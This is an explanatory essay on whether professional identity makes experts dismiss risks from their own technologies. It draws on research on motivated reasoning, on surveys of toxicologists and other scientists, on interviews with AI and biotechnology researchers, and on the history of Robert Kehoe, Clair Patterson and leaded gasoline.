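# Professional identity and experts' dismissal of risks from their own technologies

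## What does it mean to say that professional identity makes experts dismiss a risk?

Professional identity is the part of a person's sense of who they are and what they are worth that comes from their occupation and its purpose. A molecular biologist, for example, may think of herself as someone whose work will cure disease. A warning that the work is dangerous then threatens her sense of herself as well as her salary. Experts have sometimes played down hazards in their own technologies, and one explanation is that they were protecting this sense of themselves. Evidence for testing that explanation comes from the disputes over leaded gasoline, the ozone layer, recombinant DNA (genes spliced from one organism into another) and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules), and from the current dispute among AI researchers over catastrophic AI risk.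 Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, either through misuse or by acting against its makers' intentions.

On June 9, 1966, Robert Kehoe, the leading American specialist on lead poisoning, testified before a Senate subcommittee on air and water pollution. Its chairman, Edmund Muskie, asked whether medical experts agreed that lead did no harm below the level of outright poisoning. Kehoe said that agreement was incomplete and that not many people would be as certain as he was. "But you are certain?" Muskie asked. Kehoe's reply began "Not certain about it" (U.S. Senate, *Stenographic Transcript of Hearings Before the Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution*, 1966). He said that these were the probabilities and that there were still observations to make, then added that he had more experience in the field than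 anybody else alive.

Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, quotes the exchange without the disclaimer, so Kehoe's reply reads as a boast in place of an answer. The fuller version is less damning, because Kehoe conceded the uncertainty before offering his own standing as a reason to trust him anyway. One exchange cannot show whether that standing affected how he read the evidence or only how he talked about it.

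Dismissing a warning here means setting it aside without an inquiry that could have confirmed it. An expert who runs a fair test, finds nothing and rejects the warning has not dismissed it, even if the test later turns out to have missed something. But an expert can do years of research and still dismiss a warning, if that research could not have confirmed it. Kehoe had run experiments on human subjects since the 1930s, but Needleman argues that lead had contaminated the laboratory's reagents, instruments and air, along with the people Kehoe used for comparison.

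A consensus shift is a lasting change in most specialists' stated views of a hazard and in their official assessments of it. The shift can be in either direction, so it includes a profession becoming less worried because of good evidence. A false alarm is a warning about a hazard that later evidence shows to be absent or very small. An insider is someone whose standing depends on the technology in question, and an outsider is anyone else. Insiders need not be paid by an industry, and outsiders may know the relevant science just as well.

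### Reasoning toward a wanted conclusion

The psychological half of the identity explanation rests on motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants. Kunda (1990) reviewed the experiments in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* and proposed that people cannot simply believe what they like, so they try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. What they want to believe influences which memories, beliefs and rules of inference come to mind as they build it. They feel objective because they notice only the justification and not this influence.

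Kunda's own caffeine study shows the effect and the main difficulty in proving it. Subjects read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. But the heavy consumers may have already thought caffeine harmless, and that prior belief could explain their doubt without any motive to dismiss the risk. The men in the study helped to answer this objection. They presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine as the women, but the article gave them nothing to fear, and heavy and light consumers among them were equally convinced. Among the women, the difference appeared only when the article described the risks as serious.

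In a later experiment, Sherman and Kunda gave people a detailed description of a study linking caffeine to the course of a disease. Those with a reason to dislike the finding listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound. They still recognised the strong parts as strong, but less so than other readers did. A specialist can find a real flaw in almost any study, so a competent technical objection does not show whether the reasoning behind it was motivated. Kunda concedes that prior beliefs rather than motivation could explain the results of most experiments on how people evaluate research, since only a few researchers tried to rule this out. The problem is worse with experts than with students, because an expert's prior belief about a technology may come from decades of work on it and may be well founded.

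Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, developed the narrower idea that people protect their place in a group. They studied 1,800 people to find out why white men in the United States worry less about many hazards than women and minorities do. Race and gender mattered only in combination with cultural outlook. White men's average level of concern was low because of those who favoured hierarchy and individualism. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a post by one of the researchers, these men make up less than a sixth of the population, and the gap disappears once their extreme skepticism is taken into account. Guns are the clearest example. In this group, owning a gun supports a man's role as protector and provider, so a claim that guns are dangerous also challenges that role.

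The same post notes that if identity is at work, people should dismiss risks selectively, rather than dismissing all risks as someone who is merely bold would. The men who dismiss the risks of guns or pollution should worry about the risks of regulation where it threatens their status, and the post reports new survey data in which they do.

The 2007 study measured cultural outlook, not occupation, so applying its finding to professions requires a further inference. The one large test on professionals had the opposite result. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public problems of statutory interpretation designed to trigger political bias. The public divided along cultural lines, and so did the students, a little less sharply. The judges did not, although they were as polarized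 as everyone else about climate change and marijuana. Training seems to protect professional judgment, but only within the profession's own domain.

This is strong evidence against a crude version of the identity explanation. It does not rule out the version at issue here, because the legal problems set judges' political loyalties against their professional training, and nothing in them suggested that judging itself did harm. When a warning concerns the profession's own work, professional habits and self-respect may both favour the reassuring answer. Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, grants that some researchers have found expert scientists bending their evaluation of evidence toward results they hoped for.

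### Deciding who may judge

A profession can also publicly dismiss a warning by denying that the person who gave it is competent. Sociologists call this boundary work, meaning a profession's efforts to define who counts as a competent judge of a question. Gieryn (1983) introduced the term in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, a study of how scientists describe science when they want authority, money or freedom from control. His main example is John Tyndall, who lectured on science to the Victorian public and stressed different qualities of science depending on the rival. He presented it as empirical and useful against the clergy, but as theoretical and pure against engineers, whose work was if anything more useful. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, since science has all of these qualities.

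In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists used the same method against phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull. George Combe, the leading phrenologist there, told his audiences to check the claims for themselves. The anatomists replied that only people with the right training could judge them. The anatomists won, and Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic. Phrenology was wrong, so this case shows that boundary work can exclude false claims as well as unwelcome truths. Its presence therefore does not show that the excluded party was right.

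Gieryn's third case is closest to disputes about risk. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel considered whether open scientific communication was helping the Soviet military. The panel argued against controls by sharply distinguishing basic university research from technology, and it attributed the leaks to equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. It played down that distinction when it argued for resources, reminding legislators that basic research leads to technology. Gieryn argues that scientists draw such distinctions partly to escape blame for what other people do with scientific knowledge.

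Suppose a chemist answers a warning about a solvent by pointing out that its author is a geologist. That may be a fair reason to check the warning more carefully, but if the chemist says nothing else, this is dismissal. The reply still does not show the chemist's motive, because boundary work (separating experts from outsiders) can protect a budget as well as self-respect.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

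Professional identity may explain why an expert dismisses a warning, but financial interest, a stricter standard of evidence, or lack of knowledge about the hazard could instead plausibly explain it. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

If money makes experts dismiss a risk, specialists with the same training but no income from the industry should take the warning more seriously. Paid experts should become more open to it when the funding stops or when the company finds a profitable substitute. They may also say different things in private and in public, since people can defend a product for pay without believing in it.

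If professional identity makes experts dismiss a risk, colleagues whom the industry does not pay, including retired ones, should dismiss it too. The dismissal should be strongest in those who care most about the profession, since *When research is me-search* cites earlier findings that people who identify strongly with a group do more to discredit research that threatens it. It should also be selective, as it was with the gun owners. Kunda describes research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own beliefs. People in those experiments normally changed their attitudes to fit what they had done, but they stopped doing so when they had some unrelated way to conclude that they were not fools. By analogy, a profession's resistance should ease once its members can see an honourable part for themselves in dealing with the hazard. If that part also paid well, the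 change would not show that identity had caused the resistance, because money would explain it equally well.

An expert may dismiss a risk simply because they hold a strict standard of evidence. Much depends on the burden of proof, the rule for which side must produce evidence, and how much, before anything is done. Muskie (1975), in *Setting Environmental Standards*, complained that a federal appeals court had set aside a rule phasing out leaded gasoline because nobody had proved a specific link between the pollutant and a precise effect on health. The judges asked for that proof even though they had not built careers on lead. An expert who sincerely holds a strict standard should apply it equally to warnings about other people's technologies and to claims of safety, say beforehand what finding would be enough, and accept that finding when it comes. Kehoe's testimony does poorly on this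 count. He told Muskie that the evidence of stored lead escaping from bone was too fragmentary to trust, but that it was enough to justify disagreeing with the Surgeon General.

Lack of knowledge is the least dramatic of the four explanations and is easy to underrate. Someone can know how to make a compound without knowing what it does in the upper atmosphere or in a child's brain. Long experience can make matters worse. *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks of Technology?*, a *Scientific American* column, notes that people tend not to fear what is familiar, and that the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill blamed complacency among executives, engineers and government officials. If ignorance is the cause, outsiders who lack the same knowledge should be just as unworried, insiders who dismiss the warning should often get its argument wrong, and a clear measurement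 should change minds fairly quickly, whoever made it.

If the identity account is right, information alone should have less effect. Some versions also claim that the best reasoners become the most polarized, because they are best at finding objections. That claim is less certain. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* argues that the research behind it covers only a few issues and may not generalize.

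These causes can also reinforce one another. An expert who feels no threat to his field may never read the toxicology, while one who does feel a threat may avoid it. Both look ignorant to an observer, who can tell them apart by how they respond when someone shows them the toxicology.

### Why identity and money are hard to separate

Comparing paid experts with unpaid colleagues rarely isolates the effect of payment, because the same appointment usually brings both a salary and a reputation. An academic who takes nothing from industry still depends on grants, students and prizes, which become scarce if the field falls into disgrace. Funders may also prefer to support people who already find the technology safe, so payment and opinion can be correlated even when no payment has changed anyone's mind.

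Retirement helps a little in separating the effect of identity from that of pay, because an expert who no longer draws a salary may still identify with his life's work. Kehoe left his post as medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, at the end of 1958, and retired from his university laboratory in 1965. His testimony in 1966 was as reassuring as ever. Identity would explain that better than a current salary would, but sincere belief would also explain it, as would an ordinary reluctance to contradict what he had said for thirty years.

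Lead is a poor case for separating the two motives because, as Needleman describes it, industry supplied nearly all the research money for decades and there were few independent lead specialists to compare with Kehoe. The ozone dispute is a better case because it involved chemists inside and outside the companies that made the suspect products. In recombinant DNA and mirror life, researchers raised the alarm about their own field against both their interests and their pride, which shows that neither motive always determines how experts respond to a risk. AI is another difficult case because the money involved is very large, many of the people who earn it have also devoted their working lives to the field, and academics without company pay offer only a partial comparison.

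## Do experts see less risk in their own field than other scientists do?

Experts usually see less risk in their own field than other scientists do, but their employer also matters, and nanotechnologists worried more than the public about the hazards closest to their own work. Most research on experts' views of risk compares them with the public, and the experts usually worry less. In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues found that the Canadian public was more likely than Canadian toxicologists to see a high risk in 36 of 38 hazards. This is weak evidence about professional identity, because toxicologists also know far more toxicology than the public. Comparing experts with scientists from other fields is more useful.

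### Toxicologists inside and outside industry

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, surveyed 170 American toxicologists and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, about chemicals. The sample sizes come from a shorter article of the same title by Neil (formerly Kraus), Malmfors and Slovic. Several questions concerned animal tests, which toxicologists use to estimate how a chemical would affect people. Toxicologists in industry were somewhat more confident than other toxicologists that such tests are valid in general, but less confident that a result applied to humans when a test had linked a chemical to cancer.

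Slovic and colleagues repeated the survey with 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated it with 312 British toxicologists in 1994 (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). The table shows how many in each group agreed with two statements. The general statement was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The cancer statement was that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will do so in humans.

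| Country | Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cancer | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | General | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| Canada | Cancer | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | General | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |
| Britain | Cancer | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

In Canada, agreement among industry toxicologists was 26 percentage points lower for the cancer statement than for the general one, about twice the difference among academics. In Britain, agreement among industry toxicologists was 22 points lower for the cancer statement, while academics agreed with it slightly more than with the general one. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict that people trust a test less when its results are unwelcome.

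Some of this doubt was reasonable, though. 85.5% of the British toxicologists agreed that animal studies overestimate the risk to humans because some cancers appear only at the very large doses given to laboratory animals. That belief is a reason to doubt a positive result more than animal tests in general. British government toxicologists, who had no commercial interest in chemicals, also agreed less with the cancer statement, by 15 points.

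Industry toxicologists may be more doubtful for reasons other than pay. They had more experience of testing products, and academics had less experience of assessing risks. Women in the British survey were more likely than men to see a moderate or high risk in 27 of 29 hazards, and they made up 38% of the academics but 23% of the industry toxicologists. British academics were also much more likely than industry toxicologists to see a substantial risk in alcohol and suntanning, which chemical companies have no need to defend. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from a general difference in outlook. Slovic and colleagues warn that the Canadian groups were small, with 37 to 60 people in each, and say they could not separate the causes.

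Comparing toxicologists in universities with those in industry tests the effect of money better than the effect of professional identity, because both groups belong to the same profession. Academic toxicologists' self-respect may even depend on animal tests being informative, which would give them a reason to believe a result showing that a chemical is harmful.

### Nuclear waste, as physicists and biologists see it

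In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) compared 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Regardless of field, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw more risk than business consultants or scientists in federal organisations and private laboratories.

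In *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues evidently describe the same survey. They wrote to members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities, and most replied. The scientists rated four stages, from producing nuclear energy to storing the waste permanently, on a scale from "extreme risk" to "no risk". About 43% of the scientists thought permanent storage posed slight or no risk, compared with 14% of the public.

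The survey suggests that the disciplines differ in their general attitude to environmental hazards. Life scientists saw more environmental risk of every kind than physicists and engineers did, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people without their consent. If physicists had been defending their own technology, they should have been unusually calm about nuclear waste in particular. Physicists and engineers may regard nuclear power as an achievement of their own professions, which would fit the identity explanation, but most of them probably had no personal stake in it.

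Scientists in different fields also know different things. A biologist may understand what radiation does to tissue, while an engineer may understand how likely a container is to leak. Judging the overall risk of nuclear waste requires both kinds of knowledge, which takes almost any specialist beyond their expertise. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that values influence scientists' views of risk most at the limits of their expertise. This fits the finding that judges resisted political bias on legal problems but not on climate change.

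Values can make a hazard look larger as well as smaller. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that some elite groups' growing worry about new technologies was partly a substitute for deeper criticisms of American society. This explanation may fit politicians better than scientists, since Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology was an important predictor of how state legislators, but not scientists, saw the risk of nuclear waste.

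### Genetically modified crops, with and without industry money

Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, came closer to separating discipline from pay. They interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists and had each sort 36 statements on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Only one statement could go at each extreme, so the scientists had to show what mattered most to them. The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups people who sorted the statements in similar ways, and found two main views. Thirty-one scientists took a cautious view, stressing that the ecological effects of GM crops were unpredictable. Twenty-five took a favourable view, that the crops were useful and posed no unique risks.

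All 13 ecologists were cautious, and 22 of the 30 molecular biologists were favourable. Funding was also clearly associated with opinion. Of the 16 molecular biologists with some funding from the GM industry, 15 were favourable, compared with 7 of the 14 whose funding was entirely public.

The most informative comparison excludes scientists with industry funding. Among publicly funded university scientists, 7 of the 10 molecular biologists were favourable and none of the 12 ecologists were. Current industry pay cannot explain that difference, so something about the disciplines probably does. But the groups are very small, and the sample was not random because Kvakkestad and colleagues recruited interviewees through universities, institutes and firms.

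Training in molecular biology did not determine a scientist's opinion either. Four other publicly funded molecular biologists did risk research at an independent foundation, and all four were cautious. Kvakkestad and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the foundation attracted cautious scientists or made its scientists cautious.

The two groups seldom contradicted each other directly. The cautious scientists agreed most strongly that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to predict the risk, and the favourable scientists that each crop should be judged by its characteristics and not by how it was bred. Each group was nearly neutral on the other's statement. Scientists in each discipline seem to have felt most strongly about the part of the question they study. A molecular biologist who gives little thought to ecosystems may be protecting her field, or she may never have studied them.

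They did disagree openly about research by the GM industry. The cautious scientists had little confidence in it because of commercial influence, and the favourable scientists, most of whom had industry funding, firmly rejected that criticism.

### Nanotechnology and genomics

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, is a partial exception to the usual pattern. For *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007), Scheufele, Corley and colleagues surveyed 1,015 American adults and 363 American nanotechnology researchers, chosen because other scientists often cited their work. The researchers expected more benefits than the public did and worried less about loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. But they worried more about pollution and human health. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology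 Survey* (2007) reports that 20% of the scientists and 15% of the public were concerned about new pollution, while more than 30% of the scientists and 20% of the public were concerned about health.

A simple identity explanation does not easily account for this, because pollution and illness are the harms for which nanotechnologists would be most directly responsible. Scheufele and colleagues point out that scientists and officials had already been debating the lack of research on these risks, while the public had heard little about them. Knowledge of a hazard can evidently outweigh any wish to deny it. However, most of the nanotechnologists expressed concern about neither pollution nor illness. The survey also did not include scientists from other fields, and toxicologists might have been even more worried.

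Comparing experts with outsiders has the further weakness that the outsiders' own fields may shape their views too. This is clearest in genomics, the study of organisms' complete sets of genes. In *Technology Optimism or Pessimism about Genomic Science*, Hochschild and Sen (2015) analysed about 750 articles by prominent biologists, social scientists and law professors, and interviewed 55 experts to illustrate the range of views. Biologists and the more scientifically minded social scientists tended to be optimistic about genomics, while those closer to the humanities tended to be pessimistic. Hochschild and Sen suggest that the idea of heritable behaviour may conflict with the pessimists' own research, which explains behaviour by culture and social circumstances.

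Outsiders may have professional reasons to see a risk, just as insiders may have reasons to overlook it. If biologists rate genomics as safer than sociologists do, it could be the sociologists whose professional identity is affecting their judgment, and the size of the gap does not show which group is closer to the truth.

### AI and biotechnology researchers on their neighbours

Surveys record what scientists think of a risk but rarely how they come to ignore one. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), Nathan and Hyams asked about this in fifteen interviews of 30 to 80 minutes each. About half of the interviewees worked on AI and half on biotechnology. Four-fifths worked in the United States, and more than a third were at the top of their fields. Nathan and Hyams found them through colleagues and referrals, then looked for others to make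 the group more varied.

They were most struck by the "engineering mindset", an overriding interest in understanding how something works and building it. One senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy at all because he found it "boring and distressing". Another, who identified as a scientist, said that scientists like him were curious about what thinking is and did not care much about applications.

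These answers suggest that professional identity can lead experts to dismiss risks even if they do not weigh the evidence in a biased way. Researchers who see their job as discovery can leave the dangers to someone else and never examine the warnings. One computer scientist saw this in people developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any task a human can. The interviewee said they knew that somebody would have to build institutions and laws to control it, "but they're just thinking that it's somebody else's job". Better evidence of danger might do little to change such researchers' behaviour if they do not see assessing danger as part of their work.

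The interviewees generally presented themselves as exceptions in their field. They discussed policy in detail, from screening DNA orders to changing what journals publish, but described their colleagues as indifferent or hostile to governance. They also tended to criticize neighboring fields. One researcher had seen safety norms develop among companies that make DNA to order, and was "amazed" that designers of new proteins had none. Another doubted that weapons developers could stop dangerous information from spreading.

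Nathan and Hyams call this pattern "Collingridge misalignment", after Collingridge's 1980 argument that by the time a technology has developed, it may be too entrenched to reform. Researchers at an early stage therefore have more influence than they may realise. Nathan and Hyams argue that these researchers tend to disregard their influence, while those who worry about the technology work in a neighbouring field and have little power over it.

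The AI researcher who found policy boring also engaged in mild boundary work. He called the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, "very interesting", but said that most of its people were not AI researchers and that only a small minority took the arguments about misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) seriously. When Nathan and Hyams pressed him for something that might reduce the risks, he hesitated, then suggested regulating big technology companies. They found it notable that he did not propose changing the incentives in academic research. However, he also had a role in the private sector, so his suggestion applied to some of the people he worked with.

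People may well find it easier to see danger where their self-respect is not at stake. But Nathan and Hyams did not count how often interviewees criticised each field, and the pattern had exceptions, including an artificial life researcher who worried about misaligned AI. Some of the criticism of neighbouring fields may also have been correct. Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations of why so many interviewees saw themselves as unusual. Scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another, or the study may have attracted people with opinions. Nathan and Hyams warn against generalising from either explanation.

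### Selection, socialisation or knowledge

If nuclear engineers consistently rate reactors as safer than biologists do, the difference could come from selection, because people who already thought reactors safe may have been more willing to become nuclear engineers. It could also come from socialisation, since training, colleagues and years of effort may have made the engineers less worried regardless of the evidence. Or it could come from knowledge, as the engineers may have learned true and reassuring facts about reactors.

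Of these explanations, socialisation is closest to the claim that professional identity makes experts dismiss risks. With selection, the belief leads to the career, although the career may later make the belief harder to give up. Selection can also happen without anyone thinking about risk. According to the Scientific American column, it is unsurprising that scientists' views resemble those of white men in general, since most scientists are white men. If the engineers' estimate of the risk is lower because they know more, it is the better estimate.

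A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations, even by comparing newcomers with veterans, because worried people may have left the field and generations may differ. A couple of interviewees in Nathan and Hyams's study thought that younger researchers were more concerned about catastrophe. Researchers may become less concerned over their careers, or the younger generation may stay worried.

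In the British toxicology survey, Slovic and colleagues gave everyone the same results from tests on mice and rats without naming the chemical. Toxicologists with more years of experimental work were slightly more likely to see strong evidence of cancer, whereas they would have been less likely to if long experience simply made people complacent. But the correlation was only 0.19, and academics spent more time on research than industry toxicologists did, so this too may be an effect of where they worked.

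A better study could question students before they choose a field and follow all of them, including those who choose another field or drop out. Selection would appear as a difference between those who enter the field and those who don't, or between those who stay and those who leave, while socialisation and knowledge would both appear as changes after entry. To separate those two, researchers could teach the technical material to randomly chosen outsiders. If the outsiders came to see as little risk as the insiders do, knowledge would be enough to explain the insiders' view. Researchers could also compare applicants who narrowly won a fellowship in the field with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be alike beforehand, so later differences would probably come from entering the field.

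An experiment could also test for a double standard. Specialists would all judge the methods of the same study, which reported an alarming safety result, but half would read that it concerned their own technology and half that it concerned a neighbouring one. Harsher judgments from the first group would suggest motivated reasoning, though prior beliefs could also explain them. Everyone in the toxicology surveys judged identical data on an unnamed chemical, which is half of such an experiment, but no group was told whose product it was. The surveys did show how much room for judgment experts have, since only 8 of the 312 British toxicologists agreed with the official American panel on all four sets of animals.

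None of the studies described here followed scientists over time or randomly assigned them to fields, training or labels. Surveys that compare AI researchers at a single point in time have the same limitation. It is easier to judge whether insiders' confidence came from knowledge after someone has measured the hazard.

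## How did lead specialists defend leaded gasoline for forty years?

Lead specialists defended leaded gasoline by demanding that its critics prove harm, while the companies selling it paid for almost all the research that could have proved it. Robert Kehoe also made a basic mistake in this research. He thought he had found people with only natural amounts of lead in their bodies, but they had absorbed lead from a factory and probably from glazed dishes. The geochemist Clair Patterson, who had set out to measure the age of the Earth, showed how large the mistake was.

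### The factory deaths and the 1925 conference

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped gasoline engines from "knocking", a fault that limited their power. The company had already received warnings when it put leaded gasoline on sale in February 1923. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, describe a letter of October 1922 in which the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the manufacturers about the danger, and Thomas Midgley, who had led the research, replied that they had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data.

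At Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, 5 of 49 workers making the additive died in late October 1924, and 35 others had palsies, tremors or hallucinations. Needleman counts 13 to 15 deaths across all three plants, while Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, counts at least 19. Midgley blamed the workers' carelessness. He washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters and said he was taking no chance whatever, although a year earlier he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

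The day after the fifth Bayway death, the federal Bureau of Mines released a study of animals that had breathed leaded exhaust, and reported no evident danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the study. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had created to sell the additive, had the right to approve anything the Bureau published. Critics, including Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and leading authority on lead, objected that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up in them.

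On May 20, 1925, the Surgeon General brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington. An Ethyl representative called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God". *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from a month earlier in which the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, the additive's most forceful critic, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the government noticed.

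Kehoe, then a 31-year-old consultant to Ethyl, said that the company would stop selling leaded gasoline at once if anyone could show "an actual hazard", but that nobody should discard so valuable a product on the basis of opinion. This principle placed the burden of proof on the critics, and Nriagu (1998) argues in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that it delayed controls for nearly four decades. The medical director of a New York hospital proposed instead that the company withhold the gasoline until somebody had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous.

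Kehoe's position seemed reasonable. Nobody at the conference had measured any harm to the public, and Rosner and Markowitz report that most public health professionals thought a ban unfair without definite proof. But evidence about a slow poison takes years to appear, and the public keeps inhaling it in the meantime. A more cautious rule was available. *The Polluters* (Howard, 2011), a review of a history of pollution, recounts that Lord Kelvin led an inquiry into an outbreak of arsenic poisoning among Manchester beer drinkers in 1900. His commission knew little about the effects of small doses, so it refused to call any amount of arsenic in beer acceptable.

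The conference asked for a publicly funded committee of independent experts to study the hazard, and Ethyl suspended sales. Over seven months, the committee examined 252 workers in and around Dayton and Cincinnati: 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded gasoline, 57 who did not, and 61 men from factories with heavy lead dust. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled how companies distributed and used the fuel.

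Its members also warned that longer experience might reveal lead poisoning in susceptible people, or chronic diseases that were harder to recognise, and that conditions might change once leaded gasoline became widespread. They urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research. Their study could have detected an outbreak of ordinary lead poisoning among working adults, but not slow harm, and it did not cover children. Kovarik adds that one member estimated the public's exposure from a test in Ethyl's laboratory, in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Independent researchers found far more lead in city air in the 1960s.

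### How the research passed to industry

The Public Health Service did not fund the further studies. Kehoe had argued that since there was no evidence of immediate danger, the public should not have to pay for the studies, which should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned". But the committee had asked for more research because the danger might not be immediate.

Kehoe then did the research himself. According to Nriagu, the lead industry built and equipped Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his work, and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. Howard notes that the sponsors could also review what Kehoe published. Kehoe was proud of the laboratory's position and told the university's president that the laboratory was the only source of new information on health standards for lead.

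This monopoly made the demand for proof much harder to meet, because critics had to produce data and hardly anyone but Kehoe had the money to collect it. Evidence from elsewhere did not always lead to more research. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had suffered lead poisoning. Kovarik writes that lead industry officials offered Byers research support and threatened to sue when he refused it, and that the work did not continue. By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year.

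### How a typical level came to look natural

According to Kovarik, Kehoe argued that people absorb lead naturally, that the body can cope with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public's exposure was far below that threshold.

Kehoe's evidence that lead was natural began with workers at the Dayton plant. He compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who did not, found lead in the blood of both groups, and concluded that it was a normal part of the body. But the comparison group worked in the same plant and was also exposed. When critics pointed this out, Kehoe went to a village outside Mexico City and tested the soil, food, water and dishes, along with the villagers' blood, urine and feces. He found lead in the villagers too, and took this as proof that it occurred naturally in the body.

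But the villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe had noticed this and tested the pottery, and in 1965 he still argued that years of heat and fat had coated the glaze, so it released almost no lead. He could have checked by comparing the villagers with people who used unglazed dishes. Even then, lead from his own laboratory's air and chemicals would have raised every reading, so a person with almost no lead in their body would have appeared to have a fair amount.

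To show that the body could cope with lead, he ran experiments in which young men collected duplicates of everything they ate and drank, including cocktails and Coca-Cola, along with all their urine and feces, some for as long as four and a half years. They excreted about as much lead as they took in. The work was painstaking, and the result may have been right for those men. But lead already in the body can do harm even when someone excretes as much as he absorbs, and experiments on young men don't reliably show how lead affects small children.

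The threshold was based on illness that a doctor could diagnose. Kehoe reported that lead poisoning did not occur below 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood, even in infants. Children who did slightly worse at school because of lead would not have counted as poisoned, no matter how many there were.

The mistake about natural lead made this threshold more plausible. If people had always had about as much lead in their bodies as Americans did in 1960, they had probably adapted to it. There was no such reason to expect adaptation if the typical level was many times the natural one.

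### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), became interested in lead because uranium decays into it at a known rate. He measured the lead in a meteorite to calculate the age of the Earth, which he published in 1956 as 4.55 billion years. Lead from the air, the water, his chemicals and even his own hair kept getting into the samples, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified reagents, where everyone wore gowns and masks.

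This gave him far cleaner measurements than Kehoe could make, and he began to ask where the contamination came from. According to Caltech, he and his colleagues found much more lead at the surface of the Pacific than in deep water. They then collected snow at 7,000 feet on Mount Lassen in northern California. Lead has several isotopes, or atoms with different masses, whose proportions depend on where the lead came from. The proportions in the snow matched those in Los Angeles air and San Diego gasoline, but not those in prehistoric sediments.

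In a September 1965 article, Patterson estimated that Americans had up to 100 times more lead in their bodies than their preindustrial ancestors, and wrote that the average resident was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". He based the estimate on a geochemical argument about how much lead would reach people without industry. In his wider research, he also gathered more direct evidence by analysing mummies from before the Iron Age, tuna from deep in the Pacific, and Greenland ice, which he could slice and date to trace atmospheric lead over time. Kovarik reports that ice cores and deep-sea sediments confirmed Patterson's finding that most of the lead in the upper layers came from human activity.

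Kehoe and Patterson could draw opposite conclusions about the same city air because they compared its lead content with different benchmarks. The air contained a little over 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre. That was about a hundredth of the concentration Kehoe considered safe, which he had put at about 100 micrograms after experiments in a test chamber. It was also more than 2,000 times the natural concentration, which Patterson estimated at 0.0005 micrograms.

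Patterson's work undermined the claim that typical amounts of lead were harmless because they were natural. It did not show that lead was making people ill, since levels could have risen a hundredfold and still been harmless. He argued that poisoning was a matter of degree, and that lead had effects below Kehoe's threshold that doctors might be unable to detect or attribute to it. This argument was reasonable, but in 1965 it still rested largely on inference.

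### How Kehoe and the industry responded

The journal had asked Kehoe to review Patterson's article before publication. In an April 1965 letter quoted by Needleman, Kehoe called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology and a "passionate supporter of a cause". He still recommended publication, so that Patterson would display his own faults.

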